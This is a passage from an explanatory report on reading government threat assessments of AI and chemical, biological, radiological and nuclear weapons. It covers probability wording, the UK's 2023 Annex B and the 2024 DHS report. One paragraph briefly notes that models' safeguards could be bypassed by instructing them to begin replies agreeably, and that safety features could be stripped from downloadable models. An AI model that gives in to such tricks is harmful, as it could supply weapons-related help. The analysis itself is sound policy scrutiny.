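# Published government assessments of AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction risk

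## How to read a published threat assessment

Since 2023 the British and American governments have published assessments of whether artificial intelligence helps people or states obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons use disease or toxins, and radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Some documents use the older phrase "weapons of mass destruction" for much the same group.

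Some judgments in published threat assessments come from intelligence analysts using secret reporting, some from government scientists testing AI models, and some mainly from what outside experts told officials. Readers outside government usually see the conclusion and little of the evidence, so they depend heavily on the exact wording.

### Who writes them, and how they become public

An intelligence assessment is a judgment about something uncertain, written for people who have to make a decision. In Britain the Joint Intelligence Organisation writes them for the Prime Minister and the National Security Council. It uses a jigsaw to explain how assessment differs from analysis. Analysis is finding the pieces and fitting them together, while assessment is describing the whole picture even though some pieces are missing. Its work is "all-source", which means it uses secret intelligence but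 often draws on press reports, think-tank papers, and what officials, academics and companies know. An official assessment can therefore rely heavily on public information. The Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of senior officials from across government, then reviews and endorses the assessment.

MI5, the domestic security service, publishes much less. MI5's *Threats and Advice* says most of the service's work is secret, though its Director General occasionally gives a public update on threats.

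The American counterpart is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the separate agencies. Its director, Jay Clayton, also took temporary charge of the White House cyber office in November 2026 (Isenstadt and Curi, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, 2026). The most formal American product is the National Intelligence Estimate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, an analyst or a small group drafts it, senior officials from all the agencies coordinate the text, and the agency heads consider it. An agency that disagrees can put its own view in the text or a footnote. Readers of a public summary without such footnotes can't tell whether any agency dissented.

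ODNI used to have a separate National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center. In its 2025 reorganisation, ODNI set out to move the centre's core functions into other parts of the office, including the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the annual public assessment. Staff cuts followed. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked for the centre back at Clayton's nomination hearing, and that Clayton did not commit to it. It is hard to tell from outside whether these changes have affected the quality of American judgments on biological weapons.

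Published threat assessments can leave out sensitive information. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote its *Annual Threat Assessment* in response to Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021. In the foreword, it offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting". The 2026 edition deals mainly with the coming year and uses information available up to 14 March. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the "external version" of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists CBRN attacks among the significant risks and acknowledges that the public register omits some highly sensitive areas. Cutting a text for publication can also change its meaning. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found striking differences between the public and classified American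 assessments of Iraq's weapons in 2002, a failure that prompted some of the standards described below.

### Three claims that look alike

A headline such as "AI raises bioweapons risk" can rest on any of three claims. The first is that a model can do something, such as answer hard questions about laboratory work. The second is that a threat actor (a person, group or state able or willing to cause harm) wants to use it that way. The third is that an attack has become more likely.

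Claims about what a model can do, what people intend, and how likely an attack is each need their own evidence. A capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, supports the first kind of claim but is not evidence of anyone's intentions. Evidence of intentions has to come from what people write, whom they contact, and what they try to buy. To show that an attack has become more likely, analysts need both kinds of evidence, plus some reason to think that the model's help would get a willing actor past whatever stopped them before.

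Official definitions and methods separate capability from intent more clearly than headlines do. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent", so a model alone, however capable, does not count as one. According to ProtectUK's *Current terrorism threat level*, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which sets Britain's terrorism threat level, considers capabilities and intentions as separate factors, along with available intelligence and timescale. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry in the risk register, also distinguishes interest in a weapon from the likelihood of its use. Terrorists, hostile states and criminals "remain interested" in CBRN methods, but the government judges that terrorists in Britain are more likely to use knives, vehicles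 or improvised explosives.

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's or group's ability to do a harmful task, compared with what they could do without it. Writers most often leave out the comparison. A model that correctly answers a question a search engine would also have answered has shown a capability but given almost no uplift. Uplift also depends on who is using the model. A novice, someone without professional training in the relevant science, may learn a great deal from a model and still fail, while a trained scientist may gain only the little they might have needed to succeed.

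One reason novices fail is that they lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. In Annex B, the UK government lists tacit knowledge, along with obtaining components and manufacturing equipment, among the barriers that remain even when information is easy to get. A model that supplies excellent text removes the information barrier, but a test made up only of written answers can't show whether the model also helps with the practical ones.

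### The two probability yardsticks

Readers can interpret ordinary words for probability differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964) recalled an American estimate of March 1951 in which analysts considered an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent wrote that the analysts' duty was to decide how likely the attack was and then find language that would convey that exact judgment. "Serious possibility" does this poorly, because one reader can take it to mean one chance in five and another four in five.

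The British and American governments now both assign numbers to the words their analysts use for probability. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), published by the UK government, includes the British scale, known as the probability yardstick. The scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for the country's analysts. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives American analysts two alternative sets of terms and discourages mixing them.

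| UK term | UK range (approximate) | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
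| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts use words such as "unlikely" because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look more precise than it is. But readers then have to know which table applies, because "unlikely" covers about 10 percentage points on the British scale and 25 on the American one. An analyst who puts an event at 42 percent would call it a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one, which would give readers very different impressions.

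British documents don't all attach the same numbers to the same words. In the 2026 risk register, "highly unlikely" means 5 to 25 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, while on the PHIA yardstick it means roughly 10 to 20 percent. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported the same 5 to 25 percent range for an earlier edition of the register, which took its labels from the PHIA yardstick. The UK government's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* requires British analysts who write all-source assessments to use the yardstick, and the American directive applies to the intelligence community. Other departments may use "likely" in its ordinary sense, without a set range.

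"Could", "may" and "can" are on neither scale. "X could happen" means only that X is possible, so it is true whether the chance is 1 percent or 90. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty* criticises this usage, giving "if X were to occur then Y might happen" as an example of a phrase that implies a judgment without making clear what the judgment is. These words are very common in writing about AI and weapons. They suit statements about what a tool is able to do, but they mislead a reader who takes them as forecasts.

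The yardsticks are also coarse at low probabilities, which matters for CBRN weapons in particular. In an invented example, there is a 10 percent chance that a group will try to make a biological weapon in the next two years, and a 3 percent chance that it will succeed if it tries. The chance of a finished weapon is 0.10 × 0.03, or 0.3 percent. If AI raises the success rate to 30 percent and the chance of an attempt stays the same, the overall chance rises tenfold to 3 percent. A British analyst would write "remote chance" both times. The American table starts at 1 percent, so it doesn't cover the earlier figure. The risk register has finer steps at this end (below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1, 1 to 5), and the risk would rise by one step. So a judgment that an attack remains a remote chance doesn't rule out a large uplift.

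### Confidence and source statements

Analytic confidence is analysts' rating of the evidence behind a judgment, stated separately from the judgment's probability. Someone who has tested a coin for years can put the chance of heads at 50 percent with high confidence. The same person might also give a candidate a 50 percent chance of winning a two-way election in a country they know nothing about, but they would have low confidence in that estimate, and a single new fact could change it a lot.

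British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The last criterion is especially important for AI, because good evidence about last year's models may not apply to this year's. The US directive from ODNI tells analysts to explain what their confidence rests on, such as the quantity and quality of sources, but gives no criteria for distinguishing high confidence from moderate. It also forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because many readers would take "likely, with high confidence" to mean "very likely".

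Both governments also want analysts to describe their evidence as a whole. ODNI strongly encourages "source summary statements", which cover the strengths and weaknesses of the sources and identify the ones that matter most to the key judgments. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) asks for something similar in a confidence statement or an "assessment base". In public documents, the source statement can be as short as one line. Annex B's lists existing and novel research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open source. Readers can tell from this that intelligence assessments played some part, but not whether the passage on weapons depends on them or on published research.

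### Five questions for one sentence

In the same *Standards* the UK government asks that judgments be falsifiable, with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Add the comparison that uplift requires and the evidence that a source statement should describe, and there are five things to ask of any published judgment: what probability it states, about whom, by when, compared with what, and on what evidence. Here is an invented sentence of a familiar kind:

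> AI could significantly help terrorists to develop biological weapons in the coming years.

The sentence states no probability. "Could" is not a term on the probability scale, and "significantly" describes the size of the help, not the chance that anything will happen. Readers can therefore agree with the sentence and still disagree about how likely the threat is.

"Terrorists" might mean a teenager alone in a bedroom or an organisation with money, recruits and a trained biologist. The likely uplift differs between the two, as does the number of such people. Read strictly, the sentence is about what a tool can do, not whether any of them wants a biological weapon, although most people would come away expecting attacks.

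A prediction about what will happen "in the coming years" has no end date, so nobody could ever show it to be wrong. In the risk register, by contrast, officials assess malicious risks over a two-year period.

A claim that AI could "help" someone build a weapon needs a baseline, such as no computer at all, a search engine and a good library, last year's models, or a knowledgeable friend. A model might be far better than no computer and barely better than a search engine and a good library. The claim also includes no evidence. It could be based on an intercepted message, a written test of a model or an informal poll of experts, and these deserve very different weight.

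An analyst who wanted to answer all five might write this instead, again with invented content:

> It is highly unlikely that, by the end of 2028, a terrorist group without a trained biologist will use AI to carry out a biological attack in the UK that it could not have carried out with internet search alone. We have low confidence in this judgment. It rests on tests of AI models and on expert opinion, and we have very little reporting on what such groups are doing.

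This is longer and duller, but much more useful. It may also be more alarming than it sounds, because "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent on the British yardstick, so the writer is allowing up to a one in five chance of a biological attack within a few years. Because confidence is low, new information could shift the estimate in either direction. If an attack did happen, AI's contribution would be hard to check even after the deadline, because investigators would have to work out what the group could have managed without it.

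When a public document leaves one of the five questions unanswered, the analysts may have had no answer, or the answer may be in the classified version. British analysts have to keep a fully referenced copy of their work for audit, so a fuller account of the evidence can exist even where the public text has only a line. Readers of the public version usually can't tell whether an answer is classified or doesn't exist, so a gap is not evidence of secret proof.

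## The UK assessment of October 2023

In the last week of October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, the British government published an analysis of the risks of AI. The announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), lists three documents. The main one is a discussion paper on "frontier AI", the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote a paper on how AI might develop by 2030, now labelled Annex A. Annex B, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, is a threat assessment, and only its entry in the announcement mentions intelligence assessments.

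Annex B is six pages long, including its cover. The passage on CBRN weapons, on the last page, is about 65 words long, and a paragraph on terrorism has two sentences. The summary mentions neither weapons nor terrorism.

### Who issued it, and for what period

Annex B does not carry the name of any agency or official. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the discussion paper that the annex accompanies, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Captain's Log, Stardate 2023* (2023), but DSIT does not run British policy on weapons of mass destruction. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2026) explains that the Home Office, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks between them. If they divided the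 work the same way in 2023, the weapons passage probably needed input from at least one of them, but readers can't tell which.

The government limited the assessment to the period "to 2025", saying that AI was changing fast, that experts had no agreed way to compare models, and that the technology could do too many different things for a longer forecast. "To 2025" could mean the start of that year, about 14 months after publication, or the end, about 26 months after. One paragraph refers instead to "the next 18 months", which would end in April 2025. The difference matters a lot for AI, where a year can separate two generations of models. The scoring below uses the end of 2025, which is the most generous reading for anything the government expected to happen and the strictest for anything it expected not to happen.

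Annex B also excludes military risks. The government repeats the exclusion in the main text but doesn't define "military". The term would normally cover a state's chemical or biological weapons programme, and the two passages on weapons are about terrorists and "non-state violent actors". Annex B therefore doesn't support any conclusion about whether AI helps states obtain CBRN weapons.

The web version is a 2023 assessment, although it is marked "Updated 28 April 2025". The change log for the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) records only one change on that date, the addition of a scenarios report as Annex C. The passages on weapons, terrorism and sources are identical to those in the original PDF, the UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*. Counting the "next 18 months" from April 2025 would put the end of that period in October 2026,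 a year and a half too late.

Although the new annex was published on 28 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, its evidence was not new. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* explains that experts developed and reviewed the scenarios "swiftly" for the 2023 summit and may have missed some evidence. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reported in July 2026 that the office had since written new scenarios. Scenarios explore possible futures, so the new set does not update a threat assessment.

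### One sentence about sources, and the word "declassified"

The one-sentence source statement in Annex B lists intelligence assessments, research, expert insights and open sources. It applies to the whole document, from fraud to quantum computing, and doesn't connect any of these sources to the weapons entry.

Politicians and journalists made the intelligence content sound firmer than it did in the document. The launch announcement kept close to the text, describing it as "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments". But Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told an audience at the Royal Society that the government was publishing "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities". He may well have been right about who wrote it. Annex B prints the same probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, and the document at one point uses their phrase "we assess".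 However, it gives no confidence ratings, and even if intelligence analysts wrote it, readers can't tell what evidence they had for a given sentence.

The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns* described the report as based "in part on declassified information from intelligence agencies". TechRound, a technology news site, used nearly the same wording but left out "in part". The word "declassified" does not appear in Annex B, the launch announcement or Sunak's speech. Officials declassify secret material by removing the restriction on it, so the word leads readers to expect former secrets in the report. The government acknowledged that its drafters had drawn on intelligence assessments, which are finished judgments and may rely heavily on public information. Annex B is better described as a public version, an unclassified text written from or alongside secret ones. Officials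 might have told the BBC more than they published, but readers can't check this from the published text. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*, in the trade press, kept the government's wording.

The three outlets also reported that AI was "likely" to help create faster and larger cyberattacks by 2025. In Annex B, the government wrote only that generative AI "can be used" for this. The same document defines "likely" as a 55 to 75 percent probability, so the outlets had turned a statement about what AI can do into a forecast with a probability the government had not given. The BBC similarly changed "can be used" in the weapons entry to what AI "could" be used for by 2025. That change is easier to defend because the entry is listed under a heading about risks that "could manifest by 2025".

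Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives a fuller account of its sources in its 2025 assessment of AI and cyberattacks. It names the team responsible and the four kinds of source it combines, including "classified intelligence", and states that it is using formal probabilistic language. The NCSC still doesn't connect particular judgments to particular sources, but readers know who made the judgments and that the assessment drew on secret material.

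### The weapons entry, phrase by phrase

The last entry in a list of six significant risks is headed "weapon instruction". In the entry's first sentence, the UK government writes that generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" about physical attacks by violent non-state actors, including with chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

The phrase "can be used" describes the present and gives no probability. It would be true even if only one person had done it once, with poor results. "Assemble knowledge" means collecting and arranging what already exists, which libraries and search engines also help people do. This is a more modest claim than many summaries of the report suggest. The government doesn't claim that AI invents new weapons or produces instructions that work. It also doesn't compare the result with what the same person could have found without AI, so the sentence doesn't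 establish any uplift, though it is consistent with a large one.

Nuclear weapons are missing from the list, and the government doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that the entry is about non-state attackers, who would find nuclear material so hard to obtain that better instructions would help them little. But the omission could also reflect a lack of evidence or a decision to keep the subject secret, and it doesn't mean the government concluded that AI poses no nuclear risk.

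The entry then describes leading companies as building safeguards of varying effectiveness, but it names no company and gives no test results. *Frontier AI*, the UK government discussion paper published alongside it, reports that users could often get round a model's safeguards with simple tricks, such as instructing it to begin its reply by agreeing. When a company released a whole model for anyone to download, people could remove its safety features fairly cheaply. Such safeguards would slow down a casual user more than a determined one.

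The last sentence says that other barriers, including components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge, "will persist", that these barriers "have been falling", and that generative AI "could accelerate this trend". "Will" is stronger than any term on the yardstick, but it applies only to the existence of barriers, not to how high they will be. The barriers began falling before chatbots existed, so AI did not cause all of the decline, and the government gives no figure for its speed. "Could accelerate" is the most worrying phrase in the entry because it extends AI's possible help from finding information to the practical work at which most novices fail. It is also the least specific, with no probability, no size and no date except the one in the list's heading.

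The assessment is more specific about hacking than about weapons. The cyber entry in the same list describes AI as "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", which gives an event, a probability and a deadline. The government may have had better evidence on hacking, or it may have been unwilling to publish a probability for weapons.

Readers could easily mistake one "almost certainly" judgment for a claim about weapons. In the main text, the government judges that AI will almost certainly continue to lower barriers for less sophisticated threat actors "seeking to conduct previously unattainable attacks". In the summary, it makes the stronger claim that AI will almost certainly "enable" them to conduct those attacks, although lower barriers make success easier without guaranteeing it. Neither version specifies the kind of attack. In the discussion paper, the government cites Annex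 B for the judgment and places it directly after a sentence about cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of biological or chemical weapons. Together, the two sentences suggest that the government was almost certain AI was making biological and chemical weapons easier to build, but Annex B contains no such judgment.

### Why supply chains can still matter

According to the paragraph on terrorism, AI "has the potential" up to 2025 to help terrorists plan attacks, develop weapons, raise money, find recruits and spread propaganda. The government adds that terrorists' reliance on supply chains for physical goods will "almost certainly remain an impediment" when they try to use AI for sophisticated physical attacks. On the yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95 percent.

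This and the weapons entry can both be true, although they may seem contradictory, because an attacker needs more than knowledge. In an invented example, a group must complete four steps in turn. It has a 40 percent chance of learning what to do, a 10 percent chance of getting the materials, a 20 percent chance of making the weapon and a 50 percent chance of using it. Its chance of completing all four is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.4 percent. If AI doubled the group's chance of learning what to do, that would be real uplift, because the overall chance would also double, to 0.8 percent. But nine in ten groups that reached the materials step would still fail there.

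Help with knowledge alone also has a limit. Even a perfect adviser could only raise the group's chance of clearing the knowledge hurdle from 40 to 100 percent, which multiplies its overall chance of success by 2.5. A novice who starts at 5 percent could improve by a factor of up to 20, but a novice's chances at the other hurdles are probably so poor that the overall chance would still be very low. A trained scientist who starts at 90 percent would gain hardly anything from better instructions. On this arithmetic, officials should worry most about a group that already has materials and facilities and lacks only the knowledge.

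The terrorism paragraph is less reassuring than "almost certainly" makes it sound, because the government is almost certain only that an impediment remains. Suppose AI doubled the group's chances at each of the knowledge, materials and production hurdles. The overall chance would rise eightfold, to 3.2 percent, but supply problems would still stop four groups in five, so the government's judgment would still be correct. This simple multiplication leaves out that real attackers retry failed steps and that easier planning may tempt more people to begin.

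Knowledge and supply are also partly connected. In the discussion paper, the government cites a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues to support its point that AI systems may give instructions on acquiring biological and chemical materials. It adds that current systems pose a risk particularly where supply chains for those materials already have weaknesses. The impediment in Annex B therefore depends partly on how well sellers check their customers, a safeguard unrelated to AI that governments can improve.

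### Digital risks first

In Annex B, the government ranks digital risks such as hacking and fraud as the most likely and highest-impact risks up to 2025. It expects risks to politics and society to become equally significant as more people use AI. It says only that physical risks "will likely rise".

The assessment puts the chance that "physical risks" will rise at 55 to 75 percent, because companies and public bodies will build AI into physical systems, including critical infrastructure, where it may fail or give attackers a way in. The text doesn't support reading this figure as the chance of a growing weapons threat. Weapons appear in a separate list, and the assessment doesn't assign them to any of its three risk categories, which it describes as overlapping.

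The ranking by impact is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A successful biological attack could do far more damage than any ordinary fraud, so digital risks can rank highest only if the assessment weighted impact by likelihood or treated a large attack before 2025 as too improbable to count. The assessment doesn't say which it did.

A project at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, arrived at the same three categories. For *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts in government, universities, companies and civil society, and found that generative AI could significantly amplify digital, physical and political risks. Consulting experts can evidently produce the broad outline of Annex B, so its categories don't indicate that it relied on secret evidence.

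Annex B concludes that governments will "highly likely not have full insight into private sector progress" and that monitoring how threat actors take up AI "will prove challenging". These limits affect both kinds of evidence a threat assessment needs: what the models can do and what dangerous people are doing with them. The Government Office for Science gives some of the reasons in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. People without access to models in development find it hard to follow their capabilities, developers disclose little about their training data, and tools for evaluating models are limited. Sunak said in his speech that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He announced an AI Safety Institute to do the testing inside government, which had barely begun to test models at the time of the October 2023 assessment. The institute published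 its results later.

### The companion paper on biological misuse

The discussion paper is the more useful of the two documents on biological and chemical weapons, although it has the lower status. The government states that the paper is not policy. Eight outside experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, reviewed and commented on it but did not endorse it.

The relevant passage begins by noting that experts disagree about how much AI will add to biological risk. According to the passage, models could already tailor scientific explanations to the user, give instructions for laboratory work, and to some extent design experiments and work out why they had failed. That last ability concerns tacit knowledge as well as information, because a beginner who can ask why an experiment failed gets some of the help an experienced colleague would give. The government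 also mentions specialised biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data. Developers often release these tools openly, and general models could make them easier to use.

The government also makes two statements that Annex B lacks. It judges that the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security is "still limited". It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether frontier AI adds anything to the baseline of existing tools such as web search, because "studies do not yet control for this". CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, were in the middle of a study of language models and biological weapons at the time of the summit.

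| | Annex B | Discussion paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological | Biological, chemical |
| Present effect of AI | AI "can be used to assemble knowledge" | "Still limited" |
| Compared with | Nothing stated | Web search, but not yet measured |
| Remaining barriers | Components, equipment, tacit knowledge | "Significant barriers" to novel laboratory work |
| Outlook | AI "could accelerate" the fall in barriers | Near-future advances could reduce some barriers |
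| Sources | One sentence for the whole document | Footnotes |

The footnotes are an advantage, but a small one in this passage. Six of the sixteen cite the same report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and list it as "forthcoming", so readers could not look it up at publication. Much of the passage depends on that report, including the points on expert disagreement, tailored instructions and the remaining barriers in the laboratory. The sentences on the "still limited" impact and on web search have no footnote.

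Annex A gives a darker picture of biological terrorism. In one of its five scenarios, intelligence services in 2030 become aware of terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with freely available AI. The Government Office for Science wrote the scenarios to help officials test their policies, deliberately left out benign futures, and warns that "scenarios are not predictions". The scenarios came from workshops with experts, so it would be a mistake to cite this one as intelligence.

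The documents support less concern about these weapons than the speech that launched them suggested. Sunak called the documents "a stark warning" and put chemical and biological weapons first among the dangers. His use of "could" in that part of the speech matches the text, but the emphasis is his own. A listener would not have guessed that Annex B leaves weapons out of its summary, or that the government considered the present effect limited in the discussion paper.

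### Scoring the forecasts

Since 2025 is over, it is possible to check some of the government's judgments.

| Judgment in Annex B | Stated probability | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will release larger, better language models | Almost certain | Correct |
| The pace of technical development will slow | Unlikely | It did not slow |
| Open-source models will be more capable than leading commercial ones | Highly unlikely | They were not |
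| AI will fully automate computer hacking | Unlikely | It did not |
| AI will go on lowering barriers for less sophisticated threat actors | Almost certain | Correct for cyberattacks, unmeasured for weapons |
| AI will speed up biotechnology and other related fields | Realistic possibility | No agreed measure |
| Supply chains will remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | No public measure |

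The evidence on hacking is the most direct. Davies (2026), in *AI cyber threat is 'months, not years' away, Western intelligence agencies warn*, reported that in June 2026, six months after the deadline, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States still thought models able to upend cybersecurity were months away. AI had already made hackers more productive by then. ADS's *Report warns AI threats increasing cyber risk* (2025) relays the NCSC's judgment of May 2025 that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) notes that observers had seen this happen by mid-2026. On barriers to entry, the Five Eyes statement nearly repeats Annex B, but in the present tense. iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*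 quotes it as saying that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors". British agencies helped write that statement, so it is only partly independent of the government's own assessment.

This is a decent record, but it deserves only modest credit. Few people in 2023 doubted that language models would improve. And when an event given a 30 percent chance does not happen, that is weak evidence about the forecast's accuracy. If the slowdown and fully automated hacking each had a 30 percent chance and were independent, the chance that neither would happen was 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent. Even if its probabilities were perfect, the government would have appeared right about both only about half the time, and someone who had given each a 10 percent chance would now look better.

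The weapons claims can't be scored in this way. "Can be used to assemble knowledge" was a statement about models in 2023. A capability evaluation could have checked it at the time, but Annex B cites none. "Has the potential to enhance" and "could accelerate" are compatible with any outcome, including no effect. The judgment on supply chains has a probability, but refuting it would require evidence that terrorists using AI no longer found materials an obstacle. The best evidence would be failed plots, and governments keep many details of those secret.

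To test the claim that AI "could accelerate this trend", analysts would need measures of how high the barriers were in 2023 and 2025, and an estimate of how high they would have been without AI. No such data are public. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, reports that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 still treats AI's effect on biological and chemical risk as hard to determine, because research is limited or might itself cause harm. A House of Lords committee had noticed part of this problem by February 2024. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion* records the committee's concern that there were no early warning indicators. The committee thought catastrophic biological attacks less likely than harms such as cyberattacks and disinformation, but would not rule them out.

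Near the end of Annex B, the government says there is a "realistic possibility" that AI would speed up biotechnology and other fields by 2025, and that the resulting increases in risk "will likely be felt beyond 2025". By the government's own account, then, much of any added biological risk would arrive after the period it chose to assess. An absence of incidents in 2024 and 2025 would match its expectations and provide little evidence about later years.

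## The US Department of Homeland Security report of 2024

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. In it he told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to find out whether people could misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. The department sent him its report in April 2024 and published it in June. Its officials expected AI to make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop, though the official in charge said this had not happened yet.

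### What the President asked for

In section 4.4 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden gave DHS 180 days to evaluate how AI could help people develop or produce CBRN weapons and how it could help counter them, with "a particular focus on biological weapons". DHS had to consult AI companies, universities, outside firms that test models, and the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Its report had to assess which types of AI model might pose a CBRN risk and recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" them, including "requirements for safety evaluations".

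Biden's order also classes a large general-purpose model as a "dual-use foundation model" if, for example, it could make CBRN weapons much easier for "non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use. This is more exact than most official language on the subject because it specifies non-experts and implies a comparison with how hard the task was before. But it is a legal definition, and Biden did not claim that any model already met it.

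Section 4.4 also required the Secretary of Defense to commission a study of AI and biological risk by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which are private institutions that advise the government on science.

### From the White House to the public

Section 4.4 required DHS to submit its report to Biden but not to publish it. By contrast, Biden asked the Treasury for a "public report" on AI and the security of banks. On 29 April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (2024) announced in a press release that it had submitted the report, and it published a fact sheet. At that point, the public could read only selected excerpts of the report, according to *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors* (Barr, 2024).

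The full 24-page text came out almost eight weeks later. MeriTalk dates the release to Friday 21 June, while Bloomberg Government dates it to the following Monday. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reports that the department published it after "apparent suggestions from presidential advisers", so the officials who wrote it may not have planned to release all of it.

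Those officials worked in the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. The Department of Homeland Security's *Securing our Nation from WMDs* (2024) traces the office to a 2018 law. Its head, Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan, said in a podcast from the Washington AI Network (2024) that the office trains and equips federal agencies and local police to detect CBRN materials; it was not an intelligence agency.

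### What AI changes for an attacker

Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) quotes the officials' broadest judgment, which is that AI tools may change the threats to the country over time, including by "influencing the means, accessibility, or likelihood of a successful CBRN attack". This is hard to disagree with because "may" has no fixed probability, "over time" sets no deadline, and the "or" means that any one of the three changes would make it true. A change in means might not affect the danger if attackers who would have succeeded anyway simply chose another weapon, but the danger could rise a great deal if AI gave many more people access to a weapon.

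Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes a second sentence, which made the headlines: wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" through malign actors' "enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks". In April, Barr had reported this without the "may", writing that AI "will" make it easier to conceptualise and conduct such attacks. The sentence covers both conceiving an attack and carrying one out, but most of the details in the press accounts concern conceiving one.

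The officials wrote that public AI tools could make it easier for malicious actors to learn what chemical and biological weapons consist of and how to develop and deliver them. They still considered access to a laboratory a hurdle, but Nextgov reports that they were concerned about "cloud labs", which customers operate over the internet. These could let someone do part of the physical work remotely and perhaps anonymously. In Annex B, the British government had listed equipment and tacit knowledge among the barriers that would persist. A cloud lab could weaken both, since the customer rents the equipment and a robot or another person does the manual work. The risk would then depend largely on how carefully the lab checks its customers.

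The officials also found that some chemical and biological AI models of the time failed often, made things up or relied on doubtful data, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). They expected the models to become more accurate with further development.

The published quotations contain little about who the attackers would be, so a reader can't judge how much AI would help them. They refer to "malign actors", a phrase that covers both an isolated amateur and a foreign army's weapons programme. MeriTalk distinguishes between state and non-state actors, but only as possible thieves of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, the journalist Nover asked Callahan which type of weapon concerned her most, and she replied that she did not want to "give away too many secrets" about where the threats were.

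### Chemical and biological weapons first

Biden had asked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the office concentrated on the first two. Callahan told Nover this was because AI had advanced further in chemistry and biology than in the nuclear field, and because some models already contained chemical and biological formulas. On the podcast she added that the public web holds more biological research for models to learn from. Another reason was that the Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on radiological and nuclear threats.

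The public report's limited coverage of nuclear weapons doesn't mean that officials thought AI made no difference to them, since a secret assessment was known to be under way. The British government, by contrast, gave no reason for leaving nuclear weapons out of Annex B.

### Gaps in the law, and what the office recommended

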